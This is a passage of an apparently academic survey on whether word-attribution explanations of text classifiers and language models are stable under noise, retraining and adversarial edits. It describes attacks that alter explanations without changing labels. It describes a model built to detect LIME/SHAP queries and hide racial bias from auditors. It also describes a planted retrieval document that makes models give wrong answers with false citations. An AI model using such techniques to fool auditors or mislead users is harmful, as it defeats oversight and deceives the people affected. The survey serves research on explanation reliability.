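RoBERTa's stability is also suspicious. It kept its label in 100% of its 10,800 cases, after rounding, including texts that had lost a fifth of their words. A classifier that gave almost every text the same label would also do this, and its word scores would be mostly noise. The paper gives no accuracy figures for these tests, so readers cannot rule that out.

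### Size, training and the choice of method

Even if the gap is real, it may come mostly from model size rather than from the difference between encoders and decoders. The smallest decoder had 56 times as many parameters as the largest encoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of design and size. Their results suggest that size explains at least part of the gap, since the flip rate fell by 44 percent from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter decoders to the 70-billion-parameter one.

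Differences in training may also explain why some models tolerate noise better than others. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) deleted random words from the inputs of eight encoders and measured how quickly the quality of their outputs declined. The rates of decline ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. The researchers then briefly trained all eight in the same way to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Afterwards the rates ranged from 1.41 to 1.57, although the models' designs had not changed. These results concern outputs, not explanations, but they make it risky to attribute any difference in noise tolerance to design alone.

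The ranking of models may also depend on the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues also tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour near a single input, but only on BERT. LIME's explanations flipped even more often than leave-one-out's, at a rate of 0.744 against 0.589 on the same 180 cases. Without LIME results for decoders, the study does not show whether they would keep their advantage under that method.

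Such rankings have reversed before when the explanation method changed. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026) compared three chest X-ray classifiers, all with nearly perfect classification scores. With one method of highlighting image regions, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777. With another, DenseNet201 ranked first and InceptionV3's score was 17.3 percent lower.

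Zhang and colleagues recommend 70-billion-parameter decoders for audits and regulatory work. Explaining a decision with one would cost 636 times as much as with BERT, which is a lot for an advantage of uncertain size.

### Scores from broken sentences

A deeper problem with leave-one-out is that deleting a word often leaves ungrammatical text. A model that has seen little such text in training may respond to it unpredictably. The fall in confidence can then reflect both the importance of the word and the effect of the unusual input.

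Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show this with an extract from a positive film review. They deleted its words one by one, starting with those that an attribution method had ranked highest:

| Remaining text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| The images and solemn words | 98.6% |
| The and solemn words | 96.4% |
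| The and words | 88.0% |
| and words | 94.2% |
| words | 94.6% |

The model's confidence fell at first, then rose again as the text lost its meaning. The model was almost 95 percent confident that "words" was positive, though a reader would find nothing positive in it.

They also examined eight BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, replacing important words with a marker for an unknown word until the label changed. On a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, the two models were almost equally accurate, but the label never changed for 9 percent of comments with BERT and 86 percent with RoBERTa. About nine in ten comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic, so RoBERTa's behaviour was arguably better. Yet RoBERTa scored lower on a common test of faithfulness, which gives explanations higher scores when removing the words they mark as important quickly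 changes the label.

In the short film reviews, hiding two important words moved the models' internal representations far from those of ordinary reviews. Crothers and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores based on hiding words can compare explanations of one model but not the explainability of different models. Their criticism is about removing many words, and leave-one-out removes only one at a time. But it still applies to the Workday comparison, because leave-one-out often started from a text that had already lost up to a fifth of its words. Some of the gap between BERT and Llama may come from how each handles incomplete texts.

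### Two hundred copies of one classifier

Unlike noise, retraining changes the model and not the text, so word positions don't shift. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) trained CamemBERT, a French encoder with 110 million parameters, to tell news from opinion in articles by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. They trained it 200 times on the same 8,000 articles, with a different random seed each time. The seed determined the starting weights of the classification layer, the order of the articles, and which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training to prevent memorisation (dropout).

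The copies' accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 percent. The researchers then selected groups of copies whose accuracies did not differ significantly, such as the 100 best, which scored between 95.4 and 96.6 percent. They compared explanations only for texts that all copies labelled the same way. This left no reason to prefer one copy over another based on accuracy or labels.

They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the parts of the layer below according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the words. The method has no randomness, so the same copy always gives the same explanation for a text, and any difference between explanations of that text must come from differences between the copies.

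The researchers correlated the word scores that different copies gave for two short news texts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. Among the 100 best copies, the correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other.

For an extract about a parliamentary motion, two copies gave most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third emphasised the words for "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three correctly classified the extract as news, but a reader would think the first two were responding to style and the third to subject matter.

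### A score for agreement between copies

Two texts are too few to show what makes explanations stable. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, therefore compared classes and tasks, again with 200 copies each. They measured stability by the mean correlation with the mean explanation:

stability of a text = mean over copies s of corr(eₛ, average explanation of the other copies)

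Here eₛ is the list of word scores from copy s, and corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Leaving each copy out of the average keeps it from being compared with itself. An example with invented scores shows the calculation for three copies and the review "Slow film, wonderfully moving":

| Copy | slow | film | wonderfully | moving | Correlation with the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
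| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.12 |

The mean of the last column is 0.47. Copies 1 and 2 largely agree, while copy 3 assigns most of the importance to "film" and "moving".

This score is higher than the correlation between two copies because averaging removes much of the variation specific to each copy. With many copies whose scores have a similar spread, a correlation of r between any two copies implies a correlation of about √r with the mean. A score of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two copies. On the same scale, the two French news texts would score about 0.39 and 0.65.

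In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert preferred this correlation to a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares how much the average scores differ between words with how much each word's score varies between copies. If two copies swap their scores for a word, neither quantity changes, even though the copies may now rank the words quite differently. The correlation does change after such a swap. But it stays the same if a constant is added to all of a copy's scores, so the researchers also recommend plotting the spread of scores for each word.

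### When one word decides the class

Loncour and colleagues began with a task that has an obvious correct explanation. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences in which one class contained the name "John" and the other had "James" in its place. RoBERTa-base learned the task perfectly, and stability was close to 1 because the explanation method gave high scores only to the name across the copies. This also supports the method itself, since it found the word that mattered. Shuffling the words of every sentence before training lowered stability slightly.

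Then they replaced "James" with a random word. The class of a sentence now depended only on whether "John" was present, and the copies still classified every sentence correctly. But stability fell to about 0.7 for sentences without "John". The true reason for their class was a missing word, and the method can score only words that are in the text. It spread the scores over the rest of the sentence, with somewhat higher scores at the beginning, at the end and near the replaced word.

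The same difficulty could arise if a model rejected a loan application for not mentioning a guarantor. Highlighting can't mark a missing word, so the applicant would see other words highlighted, and these might differ with another copy of the model.

Stability differed even more between real tasks. In one task, the models separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts with 99.8 percent accuracy. In the other, they separated French news from opinion with about 96 percent accuracy. Loncour and colleagues found a significant difference in stability, which they attribute to the more distinctive vocabulary of the scientific abstracts. The experiments with names make that plausible, but the tasks also differed in text length, language and the models used.

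### Why equally good copies disagree

Redundant inputs are one reason explanations can change when a model is retrained. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ always equals x₂. Only the sum of the weights affects its predictions, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same answers as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, but they make different inputs look important. Which pair training produces may depend on the random seed.

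In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that if equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can match every model, stay the same across models and put every pair of inputs in order. They also trained 20 copies of a decision-tree model on each of 77 public datasets, most of them tables of numbers. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of related inputs changed places in the importance ranking in more than 10 percent of the copies.

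Neighbouring words often convey overlapping information, as in "extremely poor", so the same thing can happen in text. But a small test by Caraker and colleagues found much more agreement than the French study did. They trained five copies of DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, to classify film reviews, and ranked words by how much attention they received. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.956. Only 14.5 percent of neighbouring pairs were unstable, even though a pair counted as unstable if just one copy ordered it differently. Those pairs included "not" and "bad", which changed places 40 percent of the time.

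Using attention as the explanation probably contributed to the high agreement. Training for a specific task changes the weights only slightly, so attention patterns may stay close to those of the shared starting model even when the copies use the information differently. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary and do not claim that their theorem covers attention.

Explanations also depend on how much of the model is trained. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared fully trained copies of CamemBERT with copies in which they trained only the classification layer. For one short text, they kept the seven highest-scoring words from each of 100 explanations. Only ten different words appeared across the explanations from the copies with just the classification layer trained, while those from the fully trained copies included most of the words in the text.

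All these text classifiers started from the same pretrained model, so the seed never changed most of their starting weights. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on tables and images, 100 for each source of randomness. On tables, changing the starting weights reduced the overlap between explanations more than changing the data order or dropout did, but the differences were smaller on images. If language models behave like the networks trained on tables, explanations from separately pretrained copies would differ more than those in the French study. Nobody has run the 200-copy experiment on large decoders, so Llama 70B's better results under noise don't show how well its explanations would survive retraining.

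### Why report a distribution of explanations

Explanations can differ between retrained copies of a model and still be faithful to the copy each one describes. If a bank wants to know why its deployed model rejected an application, different explanations from 199 other copies do not make the deployed model's explanation wrong.

The explanation is much weaker evidence about the application. A highlighted word may reflect the random seed more than anything every copy of the model learned from the training data, and the applicant can't tell which from a single explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about perfectly faithful explanations, because each describes one arbitrary model among many equally good ones. When the bank retrains its model, the stated reason for the same decision may change.

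Bogaert and colleagues give the example of an automated court judgment. If equally accurate copies of a model produce the same verdict but very different explanations, showing the defendant only one explanation is partly arbitrary, however convincing it sounds. They therefore argue for describing the whole distribution of explanations. A plot can show each word's typical score and how much it varies between copies. A word such as "guarantor" probably matters to the task if most copies give it a high score, but it may matter only to particular copies if just a few do.

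An average explanation alone would hide this. Suppose half the copies rely on punctuation and half on political names. The average highlights both, although no copy uses both. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert raise the possibility of such clusters but have not established that they exist. Apicella and colleagues likewise advise reporting the spread next to any averaged explanation, for example as the share of copies that rank each word near the top. (Averaging can also make explanations steadier, which a later section covers.)

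A distribution is harder to read than a single explanation. In the French study, almost every word scored above zero in at least some copies, so a few reasons no longer stood out in the plots. A distribution also takes a lot of computation. At the reported four minutes per pass through the training data, two passes for each of 200 copies take about 27 hours on one graphics processor. That is practical for a model of CamemBERT's size but not for the largest language models, and customers of a commercial service cannot retrain the provider's model at all.

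A simpler model avoids the problem but is less accurate. Bogaert and colleagues also built a classifier from 19 features of the text, such as the share of adjectives and the number of quotation marks. Training it always produces the same solution, so it gives the same explanation every time. It classified 88.9 percent of the articles correctly, compared with 93.1 percent for the worst of the 200 CamemBERT copies.

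## Can someone change the explanation without changing the answer?

Yes, this is possible, at least for small classifiers. Swapping a few words can rearrange a model's word scores almost completely while the label stays the same. A model's owner can also build one that decides by race but produces innocent-looking explanations when auditors examine it with standard tools. It is less clear what the word swaps prove, because an edit may really change the model's reasons for reaching the same answer.

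### Two attackers with different aims

Because the label stays the same, an attacker who can edit only the input benefits by influencing the people who read the explanation. A job applicant might reword a CV so that the screening software still accepts it but no longer highlights a phrase copied from the job advertisement. A saboteur might edit an input so that the explanation makes a correct decision look absurd and a reviewer overrules it.

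A model's owner may instead want customers or regulators to approve a model they would reject if they understood it. This attacker needs explanations that look harmless for nearly every input, not just one. That is harder, but the owner has more power because they control how the model responds to an explanation tool's queries.

### Searching for words that move the explanation

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, built an attack on inputs called TextExplanationFooler. For a text s, it looks for an edited text s′ that solves

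maximise d(A(s′), A(s)), subject to label(s′) = label(s)

A(s) is the list of word scores, and d = (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two lists. The distance d is 0 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exactly reversed.

The search has three steps:

1. Blank out each word in turn and measure how far the explanation moves. Rank the words by this effect.
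2. Go through the words in that order, skipping common ones such as "the". For each word, look up 15 near-synonyms and drop those with a different part of speech.
3. Keep the replacement that moves the explanation furthest without changing the label. Stop after replacing a set share of the words.

The attacker needs the model's outputs and explanations but not its weights. The search is greedy, like TextFooler's, so it probably misses the worst case.

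In one example, a BERT-era classifier assigned a news item about an air base in Romania to the category "World" with a confidence of 0.99. The attack changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", "location" to "places" and "Romania" to "Rumania". Confidence fell only to 0.97, but the correlation between the old and new explanation scores was −0.07, so the two explanations were almost unrelated. However, the edit also changed the item's meaning, since it now names a different politician.

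The researchers tested six classifiers: three older kinds of network, plus BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which have 110 to 125 million parameters. The five datasets covered news topics, fake news, Yelp ratings, and short and long film reviews. They attacked three kinds of explanation:

- saliency, which adds up the size of the gradients for each word
- integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one
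- attention weights

The baseline attack replaced words in random order with random synonyms. TextExplanationFooler lowered the correlation more than the baseline did on every dataset, model and explanation method. Randomising only the order in which words were replaced weakened TextExplanationFooler slightly, while randomising the choice of synonym made it little better than the baseline. As in Chan and colleagues' attack on answers, most of the attack's strength came from trying many candidates.

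An attacker may not know which model or explanation method a company uses, so the researchers made edits for one combination of the two and tested them on others. These edits worked less well than edits made for the target, but better than random ones. With about a tenth of the words replaced, some lowered the correlation by around 0.4 more than the baseline did.

They also compiled a fixed list of the most frequent replacements, which an attacker can apply without querying any model. These replacements also lowered the correlation, but they include changing "movie" to "cinematographic" and "oil" to "tar", which an attentive reader would notice.

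### Counting how noticeable the edit is

A large change in an explanation matters more if it follows from an edit that nobody would notice. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

k(s) = maximum of d(A(s′), A(s)) / D(s′, s) over nearby texts s′ with the same label

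D is the distance between the two texts, for example 1 minus their similarity according to a model that turns sentences into vectors. The formula works like a Lipschitz constant for explanations, and a high k means low robustness. The short text "press the delete key" shows the effect:

| Edited text | Correlation of scores | d | Similarity of texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hit the delete key | −0.05 | 0.525 | 0.98 | about 26 |
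| newspaper the delete key | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

The unrounded values give 30 and 1.1. TextExplanationFooler produced the "newspaper" version because its synonym list doesn't account for context, and "press" can also mean newspapers. A new attack, TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA), produced the other version. It hides a word and uses a small language model to suggest replacements that fit the sentence.

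On the same models and datasets, TEA usually found values of k that were 30 to 50 percent higher when the text distance was based on sentence vectors, and 50 to 150 percent higher when it was based on how improbable the edited text was under GPT-2. TEA also changed the explanations more.

A word that fits a sentence can still change its meaning. In a sports report, TEA changed "Ben vs. the streak" to "Ben vs. the Steelers", which sets a quarterback against his own team, yet the similarity score was 0.97. The published algorithm chooses replacements by how much they change the explanation, without dividing by the text distance, so a better search might find even higher values of k.

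Such attacks also have a weakness: they may replace the words the explanation highlighted, which forces the explanation to change. Burger, Chen and Le (2023) ruled this out in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* by requiring the top-ranked words to stay in the text. Their attack, XAIFooler, targets LIME, an explanation method that Zhang and colleagues also tried on BERT. XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" in a patient's description of symptoms. The model's diagnosis was still peptic ulcers, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

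LIME's explanations also vary without any attack, because it queries the model on random variations of the text. Burger and colleagues changed only the number of variations and compared the results with LIME's default explanation. On three datasets, the average similarity was between 71.5 and 84 percent. They conclude that earlier work, which used only 500 variations, had greatly overestimated LIME's instability. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) also found that some similarity measures are so sensitive to small changes in ranking that they exaggerate how much an explanation has changed.

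### What researchers have tested since

TextExplanationFooler and TEA date from 2022, and no one seems to have published a test of either on a large decoder. Their design allows it, but it could take a lot of computation. For a 100-word text, the attack needs 100 new explanations to rank the words and up to 150 more to try 15 replacements for each of ten words. With leave-one-out, each explanation takes 101 runs of the model, so one attack could take about 25,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues found that larger decoders gave steadier explanations under ordinary noise, but that doesn't establish how they would respond to a deliberate search.

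The closest recent test on text generators concerns citations. Many systems retrieve documents, answer from them and cite a source, and users take the cited source as the basis for the answer. In *CiteShade*, Guo (2026) considers an attacker who writes just one of the retrieved documents and wants the system to give a wrong answer that cites a different, trusted document that doesn't support it.

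In tests on six open-weight models, the attack raised the rate of wrong answers from 1 to 68 percent. On the model most inclined to cite sources, up to 84 percent of attempts produced both the wrong answer and the false citation when the planted document contained explicit instructions, and 64 percent did so without them. A model's vulnerability depended on how readily it cited sources, not on its size. The attack changes the answer along with the citation, so it is not an attack on the explanation alone.

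An attacker can also leave the model and its scores unchanged and rewrite the explanation on its way to the user. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes this possibility for a financial assistant whose explanations pass through other software before appearing on a web page. There, the attacker aims to persuade users to accept a wrong answer.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) presents X-Shift, an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions but does not write text. CLIP represents each patch of an image as a vector, and a heatmap shows which patches best match a word such as "bench". X-Shift adjusts pixels so that the heatmap moves towards another target, such as the ground, while the predicted label stays "bench".

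They measured how many of the highest-scoring patches stayed the same, on a scale where 1 means all of them did. The overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO, but 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, where the attack often did little. Changes made for one version of CLIP also shifted the heatmaps of others, usually by less.

Babadi and Karimipour cite the small change in CLIP's probabilities, at most 0.004, as a sign that its predictions were stable. This is weak evidence, because some ordinary attacks in their own comparison changed the label while moving the probabilities by only about 0.0015. They also argue that every part of the attack's objective is necessary, but a version without the main heatmap term moved the heatmap more than the full attack did, leaving an overlap of 0.72 rather than 0.79. The results show that an attacker can shift CLIP's heatmaps, but they don't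 establish how chatbots that accept images would respond.

### Keeping race out of LIME and SHAP explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed what a model's owner can do. LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017, treat a model f as a black box. They generate altered copies x′ of an input, run f on them, and choose a simple model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

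The weight π(x′) reflects how similar a copy is to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME bases the weights on an ordinary measure of distance, while SHAP takes them from game theory so that the coefficients add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

Many of the altered copies are unrealistic. For data in tables, LIME adds random noise to every field, which can give a defendant a fractional number of earlier arrests. SHAP replaces some fields with typical values from other records, so a teenager may end up with a long prison record. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell real records from such copies and built it into the model:

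e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if x looks artificial

Here f is the biased model and ψ a harmless one. Real people get decisions from f, while LIME and SHAP mostly observe ψ.

They tried this on records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The biased model classified every African American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. The harmless model used one or two invented fields unrelated to race.

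| Result on unseen defendants | Attack on LIME | Attack on SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Race lost first place, one invented field | 100% | 84% |
| Race lost first place, two invented fields | nearly all | 67% |
| Same decision as the biased model | 100% | 91% |

In one LIME explanation, the score for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the invented field received the 0.42 instead. The attack on SHAP was less complete. In the 9 percent of cases where the decision changed, the detector must have misclassified a real record as artificial.

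The attack's success depended on the detector's F1 score, which combines how many artificial records it catches with how often the records it flags are artificial. A perfect detector scores 1. LIME's explanations were resistant when the detector was weak but became very vulnerable when its score exceeded 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at a score of about 0.45 and gradually worsened as the score rose.

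These experiments used tables, but text may have the same weakness, because deleting or masking words often leaves an unnatural sentence. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports how often altered news items looked less likely than 99 percent of the originals. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model, 86 to 98 percent of the altered items did after masking, and 12 to 60 percent did after deletion. For a version fine-tuned on the task, fewer than 4 percent did with either method, so a detector that relied on likelihood alone would not always work.

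Gradient-based explanations have a different weakness, because a function's slope can be steep even when its value barely changes. The function 0.001 × sin(10,000x) stays between -0.001 and 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 attack by Wang and colleagues that adds a second network to a model such as BERT. The second network doesn't affect the predictions, but its large gradients for particular tokens distort the word scores.

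Ju and colleagues object that these tricks work only on people who use explanation tools without looking at the model, because anyone who saw a built-in detector or a second network would know something was wrong. This objection is fair for researchers who study their own models, but weaker for a regulator who can only send queries, which is the situation Slack and colleagues had in mind.

### SHLIME and its limits

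A model built to mislead users of LIME did not mislead users of SHAP, which suggests combining the two. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS results almost exactly, then multiplied each field's LIME score by its SHAP score. This combination, SHLIME, kept identifying race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and declined gradually after that.

Chauhan and colleagues used detectors trained on LIME's or SHAP's queries but never trained one against SHLIME itself, which would have been the most relevant attack. They acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. They also didn't test whether SHLIME explains honest models well.

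If an attack reduces LIME's score for race to exactly zero, multiplying it by SHAP's score gives zero, whatever SHAP's score is. Multiplying two negative scores also gives a positive product, so the result no longer shows whether a field counted for or against the decision.

### Attention as evidence

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain anything. The weights are tempting to use as an explanation because the model calculates them anyway. Summarising papers by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, Ivankay and colleagues report that similar attention can accompany different predictions, and that researchers can retrain a model so that its attention changes while its outputs stay much the same.

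The retraining result matters most for manipulation because it means an owner may be able to choose what the attention weights show while keeping the model's predictions. The result does not prove that attention misrepresents the original model, since retrained copies can differ and each copy's attention weights can still explain it faithfully. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar point in defence of attention.

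Editing the input can also change a model's attention weights. TextExplanationFooler changed these weights less in Transformers than in an older network with a single attention layer. The researchers attacked each of BERT's 144 attention heads separately because they expected the effects to cancel out if averaged. Later layers in BERT were generally more vulnerable than earlier ones.

### When a changed explanation is correct

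Laugel and colleagues pointed out that an explanation may change because of the model rather than the explanation method. Suppose a model returns the larger of two numbers. Given 1.00 and 0.99, it returns 1.00, and the gradient attributes the output entirely to the first number. If the first number falls to 0.98, the model returns 0.99, and the gradient attributes the output entirely to the second number. Both explanations are correct, even though the explanation reversed when the output changed by only 0.01.

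Many neural networks contain such steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that networks built from ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero, consist of many flat pieces joined together. The output is continuous where two pieces meet, but the gradient jumps. BERT uses a smoothed version of ReLU, so its gradient changes quickly instead of jumping.

Ju and colleagues consider it a logic trap to conclude that an explanation is unreliable because it changes while the label stays the same. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the model's reasoning is unchanged, because a label reduces a long calculation to one of a few categories. Even a model guessing at random between two labels would repeat its label half the time.

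They tested this with a two-part model. The first part selected 20 percent of the words in a short film review, and the second classified the review from those words alone, so the selection shows for certain which words could affect the label. They then searched for synonyms that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the label. When comparing selections, they counted a synonym as the same word as the original.

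| Share of words replaced | Average overlap of selected words | Reviews with no selected word in common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 50.5% |

In almost a third of the reviews, replacing a tenth of the words made the model reach the same label from entirely different words. Much of the success of attacks like TextExplanationFooler could come from such changes in which words the model uses. But a model that must keep or drop each word may switch more abruptly than an ordinary classifier, which reads the whole text, so the effect may differ in size there.

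The examples from the attacks fit this objection, because the model's underlying scores changed noticeably even though the rounded confidence looked stable. When confidence in "World" fell from 0.99 to 0.97, the combined probability of all other categories tripled, from 1 to 3 percent. When "press" was replaced with "hit", that probability rose fivefold.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, draw a practical conclusion. They argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes, so a stability measure should take that behaviour into account:

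relative instability = maximum of (change in explanation / change in model)

Instability can be measured by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input, or by the change in the model's internal representation or logits. Suppose an edit changes the input by 1 percent, the internal representation by 40 percent and the explanation by 50 percent. The instability is 50 relative to the input but only 1.25 relative to the internal representation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) notes that measures based on the input alone assume the model responds similarly to similar inputs.

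Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on logistic regression and a small neural network, using three tabular datasets. They changed the inputs with random noise instead of a targeted search. No explanation method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input, did best on the two measures that use information from the model. The results don't show how stable word scores for language models would be in comparison.

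### Experiments that could tell the cases apart

In the simplest check, Burger and colleagues kept the text and the model fixed and changed only LIME's number of samples, so any difference between the explanations had to come from LIME. An attack on LIME is informative only if it alters the explanation more than changing the number of samples does.

Researchers can also attack explanations of a model when they know how it makes its decisions. Slack and colleagues knew that their model's decisions about real defendants depended on race, so an explanation that named an invented field was wrong about those decisions. The attack worked because the explanation was right about how the model treated artificial records. A similar attack on text could use Ju and colleagues' two-part model, in which the classifier receives only selected words. The attack could search for edits that change the word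 scores but not the selected words. If the highest scores then went to words that the classifier never received, the explanation method would be at fault.

Deletion tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour. Guo removed each retrieved document in turn and measured how much the probabilities of the answer's words changed. The attacker's document had the largest influence in every measured case, even though the answers cited a different document, which is strong evidence that the citations were false. When an explanation scores words by importance, a researcher could delete the old explanation's top-scoring words from the edited text, separately delete the new explanation's, and see which deletion lowers the model's confidence more.

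However, the result of such a test depends on how the researcher removes the words. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on BERT and could make any of them score best by choosing whether to delete words, replace them or fill the gaps with blank tokens. Each method tended to score best when the test removed words in a similar way to the method itself. A conclusion is safer if it holds under several kinds of removal.

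They also suggest testing explanations on models that resist adversarial examples, since such models should treat similar texts more alike. They suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions too, but that would not have excluded the Romanian news item, where confidence stayed at 0.97.

Comparing the model's internal activations before and after the edit can also help. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used this comparison to argue that its attacks changed the features extracted from a model but changed the model's own representation little. A large internal change is weaker evidence, because it need not mean that the model had a different reason for its answer. Nor did it mean more wrong answers in Labiosa and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3 and Phi-3.5.

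## How are explanations and adversarial examples related in logic?

For any classifier, a complete list of the minimal sets of features that guarantee an answer is enough to work out all the minimal sets whose change can overturn it, and vice versa, without running the model again. Each guarantee also rules out some attacks, because no permitted change to the other features can alter the answer while the features in the set stay the same. These guarantees take a lot of computation to find, and researchers have mostly done it for small networks and image classifiers, not for language models.

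### Sufficient sets and changing sets

A feature is one part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a field in a form. Let v be the input, vᵢ the value of feature i, and f(v) the model's answer. An abductive explanation, or sufficient set, is a set X of features that guarantees the answer:

f(x) = f(v) for every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X

A contrastive explanation, or changing set, is a set Y of features whose change can alter the answer:

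f(x) ≠ f(v) for at least one input x that differs from v only within Y

Abductive explanations show why a model gave a particular answer, while contrastive explanations show why it didn't give another. Both must be minimal, meaning that removing any one feature from the set makes its defining property fail.

A changing set lists the features that an adversarial example edits. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that editing k features can change the answer only if some adversarial example edits at most k features. Conversely, the features that an adversarial example edits always contain a changing set.

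Unlike word scores, these sets amount to claims that are either true or false. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, criticises common explanation methods because the same explanation can fit both an approved and a declined loan application. A set that is sufficient for approval can't fit both, because one declined application with the same values would prove it insufficient.

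### Why each list determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The sufficient sets and the changing sets are dual, meaning that the sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the changing sets, and vice versa.

This is because an attacker can edit only the features outside X when those in X are held fixed. If X contains no feature from some changing set, the attacker can edit that whole set and alter the answer, so X is not sufficient. If X hits every changing set, meaning it contains at least one feature from each, the attacker can never edit a complete changing set, so the answer cannot change. X is therefore sufficient exactly when it hits every changing set, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that do so.

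The other direction works similarly. Changing the features in Y can change the answer exactly when the features outside Y do not guarantee that answer. In that case, no sufficient set lies entirely outside Y, so Y shares at least one feature with every sufficient set.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved the first duality between explanations and adversarial examples in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. It covers rules that hold for all inputs, not explanations of a single input. Every rule that guarantees an answer contradicts every rule that guarantees a different answer on at least one feature. In their example, a model predicts whether a diner will wait for a table. One rule guarantees that the diner waits if there are some customers inside and the wait is at most an hour. Another guarantees that the diner doesn't wait if the wait is over an hour. These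 rules contradict each other on the length of the wait.

They also tested a network that distinguishes handwritten fives from sixes. For one image of a five, they let 20 pixels switch between black and white and kept the rest fixed. Any single black pixel among the 20 guaranteed the answer "5", so there were 20 explanations of one pixel each. The only way to change the answer was to make all 20 white, which produced an adversarial example that the network classified as a six.

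In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues then proved the duality for a single input. They derived it from Reiter's 1980s theorem about diagnosing faulty systems.

### A loan decision worked out in full

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a regular income (x₁) and either a guarantor (x₂) or collateral (x₃):

yes if x₁ and (x₂ or x₃), otherwise no

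The applicant has all three, so the input is (1,1,1) and the answer is yes. There are seven ways to change the input:

| Features changed | New input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1,1) | no |
| 2 | (1,0,1) | yes |
| 3 | (1,1,0) | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (1,0,0) | no |
| 1 and 2 | (0,0,1) | no |
| 1 and 3 | (0,1,0) | no |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0,0,0) | no |

The changing sets are {1} and {2,3}. Changing features 1 and 2 together also alters the answer, but {1,2} is not minimal because changing feature 1 alone is enough.

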